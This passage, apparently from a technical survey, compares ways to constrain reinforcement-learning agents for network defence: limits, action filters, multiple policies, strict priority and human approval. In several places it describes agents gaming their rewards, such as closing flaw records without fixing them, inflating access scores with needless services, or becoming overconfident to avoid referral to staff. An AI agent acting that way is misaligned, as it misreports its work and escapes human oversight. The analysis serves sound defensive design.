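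*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) also notes that the best policy under a single limit on an average may be a random mixture of two ordinary policies. In the earlier three-policy example, requiring an average continuity of at least 4 would produce a 60:40 mixture of the two extremes, with a security score of 6. Requiring a continuity of at least 4 every time would instead select the compromise policy, which no choice of weights could select.

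A limit can be wrong even if the agent always meets it. A 14-day deadline gives the agent no reason to fix a flaw on day 1 instead of day 13, although attackers may exploit the flaw well before day 13. The agent can also meet the deadline by closing the record without fixing the flaw. The quantity a limit constrains therefore needs the same checks as any reward term.

### Blocking actions

An action filter, or shield, checks each action before the agent carries it out, and rejects or replaces forbidden ones. A hospital could use one to stop an agent from restarting the patient-records server during clinic hours, or from marking a flaw as an accepted risk. Blocking the second action prevents one kind of reward hacking, whatever the weights are. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training on the action the agent actually carried out. Otherwise the agent would credit a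 blocked restart with the results of the action that replaced it.

*Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) presents an early version for network defence. The agent decides how many attack detectors to run and how suspicious a device must look before the agent reinstalls its software. Before each action, a logic solver checks whether any plan could carry it out within the expected energy budget while keeping a minimum number of detectors on every device. If no plan can, the agent receives a penalty and proposes another action in the same step. After the action, a second check penalises the agent for using too much energy or reinstalling software on too many healthy devices.

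In simulated networks of 100 and 200 devices, the trained agent defeated the attackers in 99% of cases. The check before each action raised the average reward by 17% to 70%, depending on the attacker and the network. The second check happens after the action, so it can only discourage harm. The reward was still a weighted sum of reinstallation costs, a bonus for removing the attacker and a penalty for losing, so the filter did not correct those weights.

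Newer filters often learn their rules from data. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows an agent only the actions that fit a learned map of causes and effects in an investigation. This saves the designer from listing every rule, but a gap in the map could rule out the right response. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its filter as new data arrives, and describes a trade-off between restricting the agent's exploration and letting it explore beyond the allowed actions, which it has to do to improve the filter.

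*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested filters outside security, in small grid worlds. In one, an agent without a filter learned to earn a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training. Agents with a filter broke it only a few times and earned high rewards early on. However, *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) notes that a filter prevents unsafe actions without guaranteeing that the agent learns the task.

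The designer has to know in advance which actions are unacceptable, and in which situations. A rule against disconnecting the patient-records server protects patients on an ordinary day, but it also prevents the agent from cutting off a thief who is copying the records. When Silva's filter blocks an action and finds no safe alternative, it does nothing, which may be the worst response to an attack in progress. Most simple filters also check one action at a time, so they might allow ten servers to restart in the same hour because each restart is acceptable on its own.

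### Training several policies

If people disagree about the right trade-off, the designer can train a policy for each of several weightings and let them compare the results. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) does this in an enlarged version of the CAGE Challenge 2 network, with 512-step episodes. One objective is the competition's reward, and the other is how many network services simulated users can reach on a randomly chosen machine.

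The paper reports results for 11 policies, trained with defence weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its appendix lists the scores, three of which are below. Higher is better in both columns.

| Weight on defence | Defence score | User access score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.4 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

Cutting the weight on defence from 1 to 0.4 doubled user access and lowered the defence score by 472 points, or just under one point per step. Cutting it to 0 added only another 14% to user access and lowered the defence score by more than 3,400. A manager can choose between these results without knowing what a weight of 0.4 means. Two of the 11 policies (weights 0.6 and 0.9) scored worse on both objectives than a neighbouring policy, so nobody has a reason to choose them.

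The organisation can also switch policies as circumstances change. O'Driscoll and colleagues switched halfway through an episode, and the defender's behaviour changed as intended.

The main drawback is training time. Each policy took about four hours, so 11 took less than two days. With three objectives and the same steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible weightings, and training a policy for each would take 11 days. With four objectives there are 286, which would take nearly seven weeks.

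A single network that adjusts to whichever trade-off people request would avoid this. O'Driscoll and colleagues trained one for 48 hours, but it usually produced much the same results whichever trade-off they requested. They suspect the method couldn't distinguish good actions from good luck because the attacker and the users both behaved randomly.

Keeping objectives separate during training may help even when the weights are fixed. In another test, the researchers compared ordinary training on a single sum with training that estimated future intrusions separately from future disruption and restores, then weighted the two estimates equally. The second method learned about 30% faster and reached a reward about 17% higher. Both methods used the same trade-off between the objectives, so the gain came from better learning.

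Policies trained on weighted sums still can't include every sensible compromise. O'Driscoll and colleagues tried Chebyshev scaling, which in its basic form minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best possible scores. In the three-policy example, the compromise falls 6 points short on each objective, while each extreme falls 10 short on one, so this rule would select the compromise. In O'Driscoll and colleagues' experiment, some policies did marginally better than with weighted sums, but more of them clustered at the extremes.

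Offering several policies doesn't correct a bad measure, because they all train on the same terms. The user access score counts reachable services, and the defender can start new ones. A policy could therefore score well by starting services nobody needs, and the table would show this as better access.

### Strict priority

A designer who can't put a number on a trade-off may still know which objective comes first. Under strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, the agent does as well as possible on the first objective and uses the second only to choose between policies that tie on the first.

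When objectives are ranked in strict order, a tiny gain in the first outweighs any loss in the second. Suppose one policy has a 1.00% yearly chance of a breach and causes two hours of downtime, while another has a 0.99% chance and causes 2,000 hours. If preventing breaches ranks first, the agent must choose the second policy. Downtime would matter only if the breach scores were tied, and exact ties are rare when a simulator estimates the scores, so in practice the second objective might never count.

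An obvious remedy is to ignore small differences, but this has to be done carefully. Suppose differences of up to 0.1 percentage points count as ties:

| Policy | Yearly chance of a breach | Downtime |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00% | 2 hours |
| B | 0.92% | 4 hours |
| C | 0.84% | 6 hours |

A beats B and B beats C, both on downtime, but C beats A on breaches, so the ranking is circular and no policy is best. Measuring the tolerance from the lowest achievable chance of a breach removes the cycle. If that chance is 0.84%, the rule accepts anything up to 0.94% and picks B. This turns the first objective into a limit, and the designer still has to choose a number.

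O'Driscoll and colleagues briefly tried a priority method. It ran slowly and had not matched the scores of their weighted policies when they submitted the paper, though they thought it might be better suited to enforcing limits.

Silva used a strict order inside one action filter. When the filter rejected an action, it ranked the alternatives first by whether they would immediately break any limit, then by the predicted risk of too many restores, and later by the average predicted risk across all three limits. In 100 test episodes, the defenders exceeded the restore limit in 5% and the firewall limit in 31%. They averaged 105 firewall changes against a limit of 20. The ordering could produce this kind of imbalance, but without a comparison run it isn't certain that it did.

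### Human approval

Human approval leaves the reward unchanged and has a person check the agent's proposals before they are applied to the network. Huff and colleagues designed their planner for this. It proposes a set of defences within a budget limit, and staff check the plan and carry it out. There is plenty of time to review a plan that covers a month, but there may not be during an intrusion. If approval takes twenty minutes and the attacker needs ten to reach the next machine, approval comes too late. One solution is to let the agent set up decoys on its own but require approval before it restores or disconnects a machine.

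Reviewers are most likely to catch proposals that look wrong on their own, such as switching off a database to close one flaw, but they can easily miss what the agent doesn't propose. In the weekly example with wK = 1, the agent would suggest six reasonable repairs to test machines, and the list wouldn't show that the database server was still open to attack. Each plan should therefore show the most serious flaws it leaves open. Reviewers can also miss patterns, such as one small repair every week to the same valuable server. Those who trust the same severity scores as the agent will tend to make the same mistakes.

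An organisation may also need to limit the number of proposals before it can expect anyone to review them carefully. If each review takes five minutes, the 355 restores per episode by Silva's agents without limits would need about 30 hours of staff time, while the 15.5 by the agents with limits would need less than an hour and a half.

Some designs refer only uncertain decisions to a person. Silva included such a check, meant to intervene when the probability of the agent's preferred action was below a threshold. The default threshold was zero, so low confidence could never trigger the check, and the results were identical to those of another version. The test therefore provides no evidence about how well human approval works.

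A more basic weakness of referring decisions by confidence is that an agent trained on a faulty reward can be very confident about exploiting the fault. Silva's more elaborate agent received a small penalty whenever the safety software overrode it. If referrals to staff carried such a penalty, an agent could avoid them by becoming more confident in its choices, whether or not they were good. Referring decisions by the type of action and the importance of the machine would be safer, because the agent can't change either.

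Approval can also become a faulty reward if the organisation trains the agent on its reviewers' decisions, because the agent would learn to propose whatever busy reviewers tend to approve.

### Matching the method to the problem

An organisation can combine these methods. A patching agent might use a weighted sum for routine repairs, a limit on overdue flaws, a filter that stops it from editing records, and human approval for anything that interrupts an important service.

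| Situation | Method | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on the exchange rates, and no likely outcome is unacceptable (for example, ordering minor repairs) | Weighted sum | Break-even points over whole episodes |
| A quantity has no meaningful threshold, but less of it is better | Weighted sum | Whether the agent stops acting altogether |
| A law, contract or policy sets a measurable threshold that staff can meet | Limit | Share of episodes over the limit, weights that keep growing, and the score for doing nothing |
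| A particular action is never acceptable in a recognisable situation | Action filter | What replaces the blocked action, and harm that builds up over many allowed actions |
| Managers disagree about a trade-off, or it changes over time | Several policies | Training time, and policies that are worse on every objective |
| One objective really does outweigh any amount of another | Strict priority | Tiny gains that cause large losses |
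| Decisions are few, serious and slow enough to review | Human approval | Important work that the agent never proposes |
| A term measures the wrong thing | None of these until the designer corrects the term | Whether the measure improves while real security doesn't |
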